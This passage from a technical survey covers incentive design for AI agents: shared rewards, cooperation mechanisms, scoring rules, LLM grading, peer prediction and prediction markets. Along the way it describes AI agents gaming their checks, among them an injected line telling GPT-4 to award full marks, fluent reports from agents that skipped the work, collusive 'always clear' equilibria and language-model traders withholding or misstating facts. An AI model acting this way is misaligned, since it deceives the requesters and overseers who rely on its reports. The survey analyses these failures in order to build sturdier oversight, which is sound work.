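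Liang and colleagues state that if $\rho$, $\gamma$ and $P$ are large enough, there is only one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each agent's choice is best at every point in the sequence. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the task succeeds. But one of the conditions is that $\rho/n$ exceeds the cost of one more point of quality, even at maximum effort. If an extra point of quality from one agent adds a point to the final score, that agent's share of the reward already covers the cost. Holmström's problem arises when the share is too small for that, so the theorem excludes the hardest case.

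The theorem also assumes that every agent contributes at least a little, on the grounds that a language model always produces some answer. But an answer can be worthless, as with the reasoning agent described earlier that learned to return blanks. The proof in the 2025 version of the paper has another gap. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate the shared reward by adding up all the agents' contributions, although their definition uses only the last agent's score. This matters for early agents, whose work counts only if later agents use it. The proof concludes that every agent contributes the maximum, but in a numerical example in the same version, the three agents contribute 0.267, 1 and 1.

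The experiments support the training method more than the incentive design. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on this reward to train a small control policy for each of three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B. When each model saw only the previous answer, the team scored 95% on school mathematics and 75% on general knowledge, compared with 92% and 70% for the best single models given worked examples. With three copies of Qwen that could see all earlier answers, the mechanism raised the mathematics score from 74% to 95%. Qwen alone scored 89% without worked examples, so much of this gain was accuracy that had been lost by chaining the models together. The comparison also doesn't show which term of the reward helped.

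The order of the models also mattered. When the smallest model went last, general knowledge scores fell to between 44% and 56%, because a weak final model can spoil good earlier work however well the reward is designed. MAC-SPGG also needs a score for each agent's output, so it can reward an answer that looks better but cannot directly reward a careful check that finds nothing wrong.

### Agreements among self-interested agents

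*CoopEval* compares ways for agents to sustain cooperation without individual scores from a judge. It uses four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators receive 2 points each and two defectors receive 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives 0. If the players agree by contract that a lone defector gives the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3 and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

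Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. The agents themselves propose contracts and mediators and vote on them. The other mechanisms rely on memory, because players either meet the same partner repeatedly or meet new partners whose past behaviour they can see.

Six models played, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, each instructed to maximise its own points. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

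| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, Fable, Muse and Opus were willing to query at their own expense. They may have behaved differently because they are newer or because the game uses the word "unsafe".

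*CoopEval* proves that repeated play, reputation with full records, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each of them, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome real models will reach. In practice, reputation did worst. The models often mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The high scores in the last column come from replacing weaker models with stronger ones, which didn't require any model to learn. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents these experiments as the start of a longer research agenda on when and why such mechanisms work.

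These agreements also depend on visible actions. A contract can fine a defector only if everyone knows who defected, and repeated play and reputation require a record of past actions. In the software repair, the requester would need a log the checking agent could not forge in order to fine that agent for skipping the tests. Mediation avoids this problem if the mediator does the work itself, for example by running the tests on the requester's own computers.

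## Scoring written reports

A requester that can run every test itself has little need to trust the checking agent. But tests may not show whether a repair will keep working through a month of heavy use, or whether the next programmer will find the code easy to follow. The requester has to pay for a judgement on these questions, and the right payment depends on whether it ever finds out if the judgement was correct.

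### Forecasts with a known outcome

Suppose the checking agent states the probability that the repair will still work in a month, and the requester pays the agent when the month is over. The requester could simply pay the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. An agent that states 70% then receives 0.7 if the repair works and 0.3 if it fails. This payment encourages exaggeration, because an agent that believes the probability is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

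A proper scoring rule pays an agent for a forecast so that its expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief. Let $r$ be the reported probability that the repair works, and let $\theta$ be 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The quadratic rule, a version of the Brier rule, pays $1-(r-\theta)^2$. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is $\ln r$ if the repair works and $\ln(1-r)$ if it fails. The table gives the expected payment to an agent whose true belief is 0.7.

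| Stated probability | Simple payment | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

An agent that believes $p$ and reports $r$ has an expected quadratic score of $1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$. The report affects only the last term, which is zero when $r=p$. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score has slope $p/r-(1-p)/(1-r)$ in $r$, which is zero only at $r=p$. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a wrong report approaches certainty, so the quadratic rule is easier to use for actual payments.

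Proper scoring rules can also reward effort that the requester does not see. An agent that expects a score of 0.79 without running the tests would expect a score of 1 from running them if they showed for certain whether the repair would last. If the requester pays 5 dollars times the score, running the tests raises the agent's expected pay by 1.05 dollars, enough to cover a test run that costs 1 dollar. All this assumes that the agent's report does not affect the outcome used to score it, an assumption the next section examines.

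### Turning prose into separate answers

Checking agents usually write prose. The requester could give a language model the report and its own later assessment, and ask it to grade the report. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that this may reward fabricated comments. Suppose the grader gives credit for every fault that appears in both texts and largely ignores the rest. An agent that has never opened the repair can then list twenty common faults and get credit for the few that happen to be present.

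The report can also contain instructions to the grader. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, added a line to student reviews telling GPT-4 to award full marks, and in their example it did so. They then marked off the student's text and warned GPT-4 about manipulation. GPT-4 detected that instruction, but a request for a slightly higher score still raised grades by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

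Their alternative, ElicitationGPT, uses the language model only to read. They developed it for peer grading, in which students review one another's homework and the instructor's review counts as the truth. The model first summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment into separate points, such as "the base case is correct". It then records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point, which shows how often the point is true. Finally, it records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or does not mention it, and a proper scoring rule scores these answers.

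For the software repair, one point might be "the repair breaks another feature", which is true of 20% of past repairs. ElicitationGPT uses a V-shaped rule, which gives the highest score to a correct answer that is unusual.

| Agent's report | Repair breaks a feature | Repair breaks nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Says it breaks a feature | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| Says it breaks nothing | 0.000 | 0.625 |
| Does not mention the point | 0.500 | 0.500 |

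An agent that knows only the 20% average expects a score of 0.5 whichever of the three reports it gives, so it gains nothing by inventing a fault. An agent that learns the answer expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. These scores follow the formula in Lu and colleagues. Wu and Hartline's printed version swaps the scores for the two mistakes, which would let an uninformed agent average 0.575 by always giving the common answer.

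The proof of honesty assumes that the agent either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the usual frequency. Wu and Hartline find this realistic for student reviews, but a model that has read the code without running it will often be only partly sure. If it assigns a 30% chance to the repair breaking a feature, stating that the feature breaks scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.56 on average, compared with 0.50 for silence and 0.44 for stating that nothing breaks. The rule therefore rewards the agent for asserting something it rates as probably false. A requester can avoid this by asking for a probability on each point and applying the quadratic rule.

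The proof also assumes that the language model reads every report correctly. If the model makes mistakes, an agent that has not looked at the work still cannot expect to score higher than it would by staying silent, whatever it writes. Even if its wording tricks the model, the result is only a fixed set of answers chosen without knowledge of the truth. However, an agent that has looked at the work may gain from misleading wording.

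Wu and Hartline tested several versions on 628 reviews from three university classes. They ranked the students by average review score and compared this ranking with rankings based on the instructor's scores for the same reviews and on overall course grades. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The ElicitationGPT version shown scores only the two topics with the most points.

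| Class (students) | ElicitationGPT and instructor | Direct GPT-4 grade and instructor | ElicitationGPT and course grade | Direct GPT-4 grade and course grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithms 1 (23) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 (24) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism design (12) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Direct grading matched the instructor's scores better in the two larger classes, while ElicitationGPT matched course grades better in all three. With so few students, the smaller differences could be due to chance. ElicitationGPT also needs a capable language model. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlation with the instructor's scores in the algorithms classes fell to 0.18 and 0.11.

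### Agreement with people and resistance to tricks

Many scoring rules are proper, and some fit human priorities better than others. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the proper rule closest to the instructor's own scores. For each point, the rule has six numbers, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. They choose the numbers that minimise the squared gap from the instructor's scores while keeping honesty optimal. The problem is convex, so a standard search finds the best solution.

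On 22 assignments from the same two algorithms classes, the fitted rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for an unfitted version of ElicitationGPT. The fitted rule gave most weight to points about correctness and very little to points about clarity. But the rule has six numbers per point and each assignment had only about 23 reviews, so the agreement could be weaker on new reviews.

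*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tests the two qualities separately. A metric has statistical alignment if its scores correlate with human ratings. It has strategic alignment if its scores fall when a text loses information and do not rise when someone rewrites the text without adding information. The seven datasets cover peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some tests degraded the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict. Others tried to raise scores through manipulations such as rephrasing, adding empty filler or making claims stronger.

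The metrics they favour estimate the mutual information (introduced earlier for messages) between a report and an independent reference. Rewriting a report without new access to the facts cannot increase this quantity. Their new metric splits the reference into single statements and asks a language model which ones the report supports. It then repeats this with a reference for an unrelated task and subtracts the second score from the first. In simplified form, a report that supports 6 of 10 statements in its own reference and 2 of 10 in the unrelated one scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Adding generic filler that supports one more statement in each reference leaves the score at 0.4.

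| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised scores (of 30) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct grading by four language models | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| GEM, based on the probability of the reference text | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI, which compares whole reports | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New metric, which compares statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

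Direct grading agreed best with people but was the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 20 of the 30 manipulations as a direct grader and none when it supplied the judgements for the new metric, so the choice of model does not explain the weakness. Direct graders also tended to reward plausible answers from a writer that had seen little of the source. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these answers more than one standard deviation above the originals. A checking agent that skips the tests and writes a fluent report would produce this kind of text.

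The zeros in the last column can mislead, because a metric passed if scores did not rise by a statistically significant amount. A metric that returned random numbers would pass almost every time. TVD-MI may have benefited from this, since it also missed 15 degradations. The new metric's record is more convincing because it missed only three. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, and an agent trained against the metric could find others.

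### Peer prediction

Some judgements, such as whether the repaired code is easy to follow, may never be verified. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which scores such judgements without using the true answer. The method pays for each report according to how well it predicts another agent's report.

Suppose two checking agents read each repair and privately find the code clear or messy. The requester knows from experience that each finds 75% of repairs clear. When one agent finds a repair clear, the other does too 80% of the time. When one finds it messy, the other still finds it clear 60% of the time. The agents report only "clear" or "messy". The requester treats a report of "clear" as an 80% forecast that the other agent will report "clear", and a report of "messy" as a 60% forecast of the same thing. It then scores each forecast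 with the quadratic rule.

| Agent's report | Other agent reports "clear" | Other agent reports "messy" |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Clear" | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| "Messy" | 0.84 | 0.64 |

An agent that finds the code messy still expects the other agent to report "clear", so a plain reward for agreement would lead it to lie. Under peer prediction, it expects a score of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 if it reports honestly and 0.72 if it reports "clear". An agent that finds the code clear expects 0.84 if it reports honestly and 0.80 if it lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, with an average score of 0.82.

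But honesty is best only because the other agent is honest. If the other agent always reports "clear", then reporting "clear" earns 0.96 and reporting "messy" earns 0.84, whatever the code looks like. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both agents to always report "clear". They earn more this way than by being honest, without reading the code, but their reports convey nothing about it. Always reporting "messy" is a third equilibrium, which earns each agent 0.64.

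The incentive to read the code is also weak. If its partner is honest, an agent that reports "clear" without looking has an expected score of 0.81, only 0.01 less than an agent that reads the code and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues note that the requester can scale up payments to cover effort. But if reading costs 1 dollar, the scores here must be multiplied by at least 100, and an honest agent's pay for one report would range from 36 to 96 dollars. The requester could lower the average payment by subtracting a fixed fee, but payments would still vary by 60 dollars.

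Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) show in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the honest equilibrium typically does not pay the most. For two possible signals, they adjust the scoring rule and payments so that it does, provided that one signal is more common than the other and the requester knows how the signals are related. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that without that knowledge, for a large class of mechanisms, honesty can never pay strictly more than certain equilibria in which agents jointly swap the labels, for example by calling clear code "messy" and messy code "clear". *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) presents a market design, related to those in the next section, in which the empty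 equilibria still exist but pay zero.

People do not always respond to peer prediction as the theory suggests. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers reported truthfully more often when paid a flat fee than when paid by peer prediction. The workers knew the payoffs, but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

### Comparing texts with a language model

Miller and colleagues' method needs the probability of one report given another, which is hard to know when reports are long texts. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate it with a language model. An agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a peer's text given the agent's text.

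Suppose the peer's report mentions that the repair fails on empty files. The language model might give this remark a probability of 2% before reading the agent's report and 20% after reading that the agent had the same concern. The agent's score then rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. But if the original bug report mentioned empty files, an agent could earn this credit by repeating it. A second version of the mechanism therefore shows the model a synopsis first. If the synopsis alone raises the probability to 20%, repeating it adds nothing to the agent's score.

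Lu and colleagues tested both versions on reviews of scientific papers, using each paper's abstract as the synopsis. They first had a language model rewrite the reviews in a uniform style, because shared phrasing can otherwise make one review help predict another. The average score fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further when they used one by the weaker GPT-3.5. Both drops were larger when the scoring used the abstract.

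They prove that careful, honest work is approximately an equilibrium if the language model's probabilities are accurate enough. The theorem covers only the case where peers are also honest and hard-working. If the peer writes the same stock praise for every repair, the best prediction of its report is that praise. Scaling up payments to cover effort also magnifies any gain from exploiting the model's errors, which matters most when careful reading adds little that a peer would also notice.

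### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that honesty is best whatever the other agents do. In their system, one model answers questions and several others judge each answer correct or incorrect. The system divides a batch of answers into two halves. For each half and each pair of judges, it counts how often both said "correct" ($a$), only the first did ($b$), only the second did ($c$) and neither did ($d$). These counts form a two-by-two table with determinant $ad-bc$, and a judge's payment from the pair is the product of the two halves' determinants.

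Suppose each half has four answers, and both judges call the same two correct and the same two incorrect. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the payment is 16. If a judge calls everything correct, two of the four counts are zero and so is the determinant. Two judges who both call everything correct therefore earn nothing, unlike in Miller and colleagues' method. Random errors also lower the expected payment. But a judge that reverses all its answers changes both determinants to −4 and still earns 16.

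In the theorem, honesty is best "whatever the others do" only in the sense that no other strategy beats it. Against an uninformative peer, every report earns zero on average. Swapping the labels always earns as much as honesty, whoever the peer is. The proof also assumes that all questions come from the same distribution, that each judge follows the same strategy on every question, and that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer.

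The last assumption matters a great deal for language models. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are long, with no relation between the two. Two honest judges are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Using proportions instead of counts, their determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both instead call long answers correct and short ones incorrect, it is 0.5² − 0 = 0.25, and the expected payment, which grows with the square of the determinant, is almost eight times as high. If one judge goes by length, the other earns nothing by being honest. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each judge's report depends only on its own verdict, but real judges read the same text and can all see its length.

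The accuracy results do not test the claim about incentives, because no judge had a reason to lie. The proof that the judges learn to be honest restricts them to strategies close to honesty from the start. With three judges of about 7 billion parameters, the majority verdict was correct on 87.0% of a set of hard science questions and 70.7% of MMLU's general knowledge questions. The best competing methods reached 78.0% and 60.0%. The strongest judge alone reached 82.9% and 62.7%, so part of the gain over those methods comes from no longer letting weak judges outvote it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, the method scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

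### Weak experts and strong models

Peer prediction might also help people supervise models more capable than any judge they trust. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, test this with several participants, which answer a question, and a separate expert model, which may be much weaker. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$ before and after reading another's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ earns

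$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

The expert does not have to know which answer is right, as long as an honest answer is more useful to it than a deceptive one for predicting what other participants write.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to choose better and worse answers for a second round of training. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scores came from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. Direct grading worked less well, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters. Three of the four models that supplied answers for scoring were honest, so this result does not show what happens when most peers deceive.

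Direct grading did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were much larger than the judge. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model higher than the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions.

A stronger expert often did worse. The table gives the correlation between scores and whether individual answers were correct.

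| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the participant's answer, while a strong one can work out the question for itself and learns little from the answer. That would account for a correlation near zero, but not for a negative one. Size is also an unreliable guide to which expert to use. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert preferred the honest version of the 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematical topics to 0.02 across the humanities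 and −0.56 for general knowledge.

Under the paper's first theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores, if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. The theorem doesn't guarantee that honesty is best against dishonest peers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, and deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, switching to honesty still raised a model's score on average, even when the other three participants were deceptive. These models deceived independently; the section on collusion covers deliberate coordination.

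The second theorem allows different beliefs but needs a large pool. The required number of participants, and of experts, is

$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\log\left(\frac K\epsilon+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $K$ measures how strongly answers are related and how much beliefs differ, $\epsilon$ is the largest gain from lying that the requester will tolerate, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $K=5$, $\epsilon=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, this comes to about 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

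A fixed expert may also be easier to exploit than the theorem suggests. In theory, identical stock answers earn nothing, because the expert already expects them. But a language model that has just read a passage tends to assign that passage a higher probability, so participants that all gave the same unusual stock answer might score well.

### When peers share their mistakes

Peer prediction works best when agents agree because they have seen the same truth, but language models can also agree because they learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This overlap was substantial and was larger for more accurate models, so a requester cannot assume that better judges will be more independent.

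Models from different companies may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These figures probably overstate the shared bias, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief about a particular event.

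The test procedure can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. A requester that gives all its judges the same prompt may therefore be causing some of their agreement.

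If both checking agents in a peer prediction scheme sincerely believe that a faulty repair is sound, both report this honestly and score well, but the requester is misinformed. No payment based only on their reports can correct this shared mistake.

The second effect is on better-informed agents. Suppose one agent notices that the code is messy in a way most models overlook, and it expects the other agent to report "clear" with probability 0.99. Under the payments in the earlier example, an honest report of "messy" earns 0.84 on average and a false report of "clear" earns 0.95, so the mechanism rewards the agent for hiding its discovery. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed agent can help the expert predict less informed ones, just as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A written report, unlike a one-word report, could do this by explaining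 why the code looks clear at first sight, but it helps only if the expert draws the right conclusion from it.

Some systems score reports against the group's own conclusion. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models answer in turn, and training weights each earlier answer by how well it helps predict the final, combined answer. An error that most of the models share can pass into the combined answer, and the training has no outside standard to correct it.

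A requester can rely less on peer reports by checking a random sample of the repairs. For example, after the agents have reported, an expert programmer could inspect one repair in ten, chosen at random. The requester would pay ten times the proper score for reports on those repairs and nothing for the others, so each agent's expected payment would be the same as if the programmer inspected every repair. Honest reporting is then each agent's best strategy, whatever the other agents report and even if they share mistakes. However, each agent's income varies more, and the programmer's judgement has to be sound.

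## Paying for evidence without letting agents grade themselves

A random check can keep one forecaster honest, but a requester with several forecasters may pay more than once for the same information. If the search, repair and checking agents all give the repair a 70% chance of lasting a month, each earns the full score, even if two of them copied the third. A prediction market pays each agent only for improving on the previous forecast.

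### A market run by a scoring rule

Suppose the market's forecast starts at 50%. Agents arrive one at a time, and each may change the forecast or leave it alone. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson, agent $t$ receives

$$\beta\ln q_t(\omega)-\beta\ln q_{t-1}(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ is the outcome that occurs, $q_t(\omega)$ is the probability that agent $t$ gave it, and $q_{t-1}(\omega)$ is the probability that the previous forecast gave it. The liquidity parameter $\beta$ sets how much money is at stake.

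Suppose $\beta$ is 10 dollars and the search agent raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the repair lasts, the agent gains 10 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 3.36 dollars. If it fails, the agent loses 10 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 5.11 dollars. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.82 dollars. It cannot change the earlier forecast, so it does best to report its true belief, as under the ordinary logarithmic rule. An agent that copies the current forecast earns nothing.

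Markets usually present the same trade as buying shares that each pay 1 dollar if the repair lasts. An automated seller raises the price a little with every share it sells. The search agent would buy 8.47 shares for 5.11 dollars, which would bring the price to 0.70 dollars per share. The agent's profit or loss is the same as before, but the requester collects the money in advance.

The intermediate forecasts cancel when all the payments are added up, so the number of agents trading does not affect the requester's maximum loss. With $n$ possible outcomes that start out equally likely, the requester can lose at most $\beta\ln n$, which is 6.93 dollars here.

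### Language models as traders

An agent that trades more than once might hide what it knows and profit from it later. But Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, cites a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky showing that, for a broad class of questions, rational traders reveal all their information through the price in every equilibrium, whether or not they plan ahead. Galanis then tested whether language models do the same.

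Each market had three traders and three facts, such as whether sales in a particular country would exceed a million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. The traders knew which combinations of facts would make a share pay out, and together they always had enough information to determine whether it would. In three versions, each trader knew one fact. In the hardest version, each trader knew two facts, and each was missing a different one.

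The January 2026 markets used eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In April, Galanis added GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 0.10 of the share's true value.

| Version | A share pays if | True facts | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | 3 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
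| Medium | All three are true | 2 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true | 3 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | 3 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The very hard version requires a trader to learn from a price that does not move. The facts are A, B and C. Trader 1 sees that B and C are true and sets the price at 0.50, from which everyone can infer that B and C are not both false. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true and also leaves the price at 0.50. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true. If C were false, trader 2 would have worked out that B was true and raised the price to 1. Trader 2 did not, so trader 3 can conclude that C is true and the share is worthless.

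Few models managed this. About two-thirds of the April markets in this version ended near 0.50, and 10% ended close to the wrong answer, compared with 30% of all the January markets. The stronger models made fewer confident mistakes but did not find the answer more often. Galanis used only one set of facts for each version, so it is hard to tell a difficult question from an awkward answer. For example, the weakest January teams drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, which was fairly close to the truth in one but far from it in the other.

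Some traders could also post public comments. Honest comments would have settled every market immediately, but allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. The models' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. When Galanis told later traders about the earlier results, including that comments had not helped, those traders withheld or misstated more of what they knew. The models had little reason to share facts, because the market paid them only for their trades.

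### Adding evidence to the market

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay traders for evidence as well as forecasts. An agent can submit a forecast, evidence such as a test log, or both. Its payment is

$$\beta(R_t)\ln q_t(\omega)-\beta(R_{t-1})\ln q_{t-1}(\omega),$$

where $R_t$ is the total quality of the evidence in the market after agent $t$ has contributed. The liquidity parameter now falls as this quality rises. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a smaller $\beta$ brings it closer to zero and gives the agent a gain.

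For example, the checking agent might submit a test log that lowers $\beta$ from 10 to 8 dollars and leave the forecast at 70%. It then earns 0.71 dollars if the repair lasts and 2.41 dollars if it fails, or 1.22 dollars on average, so it cannot lose money. For the same log, it would earn an average of 1.39 dollars if the forecast stood at 50% and 0.40 dollars if it stood at 95%. The average payment for evidence is therefore largest when the forecast is most uncertain.

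The cancellation still works, and the requester's loss is at most $\beta(R_0)\ln n$, where $R_0$ is the initial quality of the evidence. Evidence payments therefore come out of the same 6.93 dollars. Hossain and colleagues prove that if an outside event decides the outcome, each agent does best to report its true belief and submit all its evidence.

The reward for disclosure is smallest when the evidence is most conclusive. If the test log makes the checking agent 99% sure that the repair will last, moving its forecast from 70% to 99% earns it $3.09 on average, and submitting the log adds only $0.11. An agent could easily give up $0.11 to keep its methods private. The model also assumes that acquiring evidence takes no effort, though Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that good evidence often requires it.

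### Questions without an outcome

We may never find out whether the repaired code is easy to follow. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* uses the final forecast in place of the missing outcome. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, for example 10%. Each earlier agent then earns money if it predicted the final forecast better than the agent before it did.

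The last few agents receive a flat fee, because an agent near the end could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. Earlier agents have less influence, since the final forecaster sees many other reports after theirs. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if agents reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and receive information that is independent once the truth is fixed. Language models that share mistakes violate the last condition, so a long series of them may converge confidently on an error.

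*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes this design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market. It also warns against using as evidence for the design a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results of scientific replications. The organisers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate traders would be if they knew from the start that only the final price counted.

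Hossain and colleagues instead use the evidence to decide. For example, if two repairs, A and B, are competing, each piece of evidence could be a test that each repair passes or fails. The market closes after $K$ tests. If repair $i$ passes a share $\theta_i$ of them, a lottery selects it with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.

The lottery protects against agents that submit evidence selectively. An agent that has bet on A may want to withhold tests that B passes. If the repair with more passes always won, one missing test could decide a close contest. Under the lottery, an agent that holds $|E|$ tests can change the probabilities by at most $|E|/(\tau K)$ in total across all the alternatives. The table shows the effect when the market needs 100 tests and one agent holds 10.

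| Temperature | A's chance if A passes 80 and B passes 60 | A's chance if A passes all 100 and B none | Most that withholding can change A's chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 50 points |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 5 points |
| 5 | 51% | 55% | 1 point |

A high temperature makes the market hard to manipulate but also keeps its forecasts close to 50%. Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature keeps the gain from withholding evidence below any chosen limit, however small. With a starting $\beta$ of 10 dollars and a temperature of 5, their formula limits the gain to about 0.94 dollars. An agent would earn about 1.38 dollars for evidence that lowers $\beta$ to 8, so it would do better to submit that evidence than to withhold all of it. But every honest forecast in this market would have to stay between 45% and 55%.

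Hossain and colleagues reply that the requester can use the lottery only to set payments, and then choose the repair that passed the most tests. This is a good answer if withholding evidence is the only way agents can game the system.

### A model judge with stakes

Agents can also submit false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Peer prediction is a poor way to catch such evidence, because the peers may have bets of their own. Hossain and colleagues use a language model as the judge. When the evidence will decide the result, the judge accepts or rejects each item and gives its reasons. Other agents then have a limited time to dispute the ruling. They bid for the right to challenge it in a second-price auction, and the winner puts up a stake and writes a counter-argument. The judge then rules again. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger recovers its stake and earns a small reward. Otherwise,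 it forfeits the stake.

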